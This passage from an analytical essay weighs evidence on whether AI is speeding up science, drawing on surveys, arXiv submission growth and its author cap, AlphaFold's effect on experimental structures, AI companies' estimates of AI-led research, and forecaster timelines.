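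Such counts mostly miss people who use a chatbot to fix code or polish a paragraph. A 2025 survey that Aiken et al. (2026) cite found that 58 percent of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37 percent a year before. Light use of AI has evidently spread much faster than its use as a method worth naming in a paper. Only 27 percent of the researchers surveyed felt adequately trained, and only 22 percent of the Americans expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

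*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) compares AI directly with older computing. It uses publications from 2000 to 2024 to estimate the chance that a paper was novel, meaning that it introduced a term that later papers reused. The estimates allow for authors' affiliations and earlier citations.

| What the paper used | Chance of introducing a new term |
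|---|---|
| Neither AI nor a supercomputer | About 5% |
| One of the two | About 7–8% |
| Both | 16% |

If the two effects added up, papers using both would have a chance of about 10 percent. The higher figure suggests that AI and large-scale computing complement each other, and that AI alone has had no greater effect on novelty than a supercomputer alone. Bianchini and colleagues warn that their data can't establish causes, since elite institutions may adopt both technologies first. A new term is only a rough sign of a new idea.

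Recent growth in the number of papers is easier to see than growth in their value. The server arXiv hosts papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, many of them in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. According to arXiv's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, a cap it called a stopgap in response to AI.

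Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education (November 2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. Submissions per day rose only about 1 percent, so the cap may have slowed the growth. The doubling is strong evidence that writing papers has become easier, but only weak evidence that science has become faster. arXiv introduced the cap because its moderators could not keep up with AI-assisted authors, and the cap is an institutional bottleneck of the kind that held computing back.

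### What AlphaFold did to later experiments

AlphaFold has been public since 2021, long enough for its effects on laboratory work to appear. In a 2025 analysis that Google DeepMind has publicised, the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures than comparable researchers did. This suggests that structural biologists have not simply replaced experiments with AlphaFold's predictions.

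One reason is that a predicted structure makes it easier to determine the real one. Max Perutz had to attach mercury atoms to his protein, but a crystallographer today can often start from AlphaFold's prediction. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* and concluded that the predictions speed up experimental structure determination but don't replace it.

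The 40 percent figure may be too high, because ambitious groups were probably quicker to adopt AlphaFold. Still, that figure and Cavalli's finding that specialist laboratories hired more biologists suggest that a very good level 2 system can increase demand for experiments. AlphaFold removed one obstacle within a slow stage, and scientists responded by doing more work at that stage. New medicines that depend on those structures would take much longer to appear in any record.

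### AI research as the field with the fewest physical obstacles

The effects of delegation should appear first in AI research, because its experiments run on computers and its researchers know the tools best. These researchers also use the tools most. According to the Korean summary, specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 percent of the world's researchers but account for 15.2 percent of Claude Code research sessions.

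In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. If that rate continued, machines would take the lead in about 44 percent of the remaining work each year. Jones and Tonetti estimated a rate of 4.2 percent a year for the computer industry.

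The comparison overstates AI's role, because leading a task under supervision is less than taking it over. The estimate also depends on ratings by Anthropic's models, which might give Claude too much credit, just as GPT-4.1 favoured AI-assisted proposals. Anthropic also had a financial stake in the answer, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Outsiders can't check the estimate without access to the company's internal records.

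Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not speed up much. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It is also unclear how much agents speed up research at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, its researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to DeBardeleben. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but more computing power may explain part of that, and running more experiments doesn't guarantee better results.

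Diminishing returns could limit the gains even without physical obstacles. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that quickly picks all the fruit up to a certain height but can't reach the rest. *Does AI speed up research?* reports their estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Better agents can find harder improvements, so the pace of further gains depends on how fast agents improve.

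Elsewhere in computing, at least one public log shows a clear jump in new results. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of two limits, one on how many links each point can have and the other on how many links apart any two points can be. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in 2026 up to October 7, across 80 of the combinations, far more than in any earlier year in the log. The log is incomplete for earlier years, and the count doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. But anyone can check a record with a short calculation, so the records aren't open to the doubts that surround companies' estimates of their own progress.

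Anthropic's economists also calculated how much faster whole fields might progress. In statistics and computer science, they found that output would about double with current AI, and would reach 15 to 16 times its present level if AI took over every step that isn't physical. They present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. One of the study's lead authors is Benjamin Jones, whose model of research with bottlenecks appeared earlier.

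### What scientists and forecasters expect

OpenAI reported that 98 percent of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents had to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then say when it would come with AI. Anyone who expected it even slightly sooner counts towards the 98 percent, so supporters of both the delegation argument and the bottleneck argument could have given that answer. The respondents had also signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were unusually receptive to AI.

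In surveys from August 2026, 91 percent of the Anthropic employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Employees see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of rapid progress.

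An outside panel gave much later dates for a different milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

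Someone could reasonably give both answers, expecting one great discovery by 2030 and the panel's milestone around 2050. The discovery requires AI to excel once, in whatever field suits it best, while the milestone requires it to excel in every desk job. The panel also answered before most of the year's mathematical proofs appeared, and superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance to the kind of result that then came in November.

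Neither question is about the pace of science. An AI system might be "capable of" a Nobel-level discovery years before an experiment confirms it, and one that matched professionals at every desk job would still not do the laboratory work. A more useful question for forecasters would be about something scientists can count, such as the number of new drugs that pass Phase III trials in 2035.
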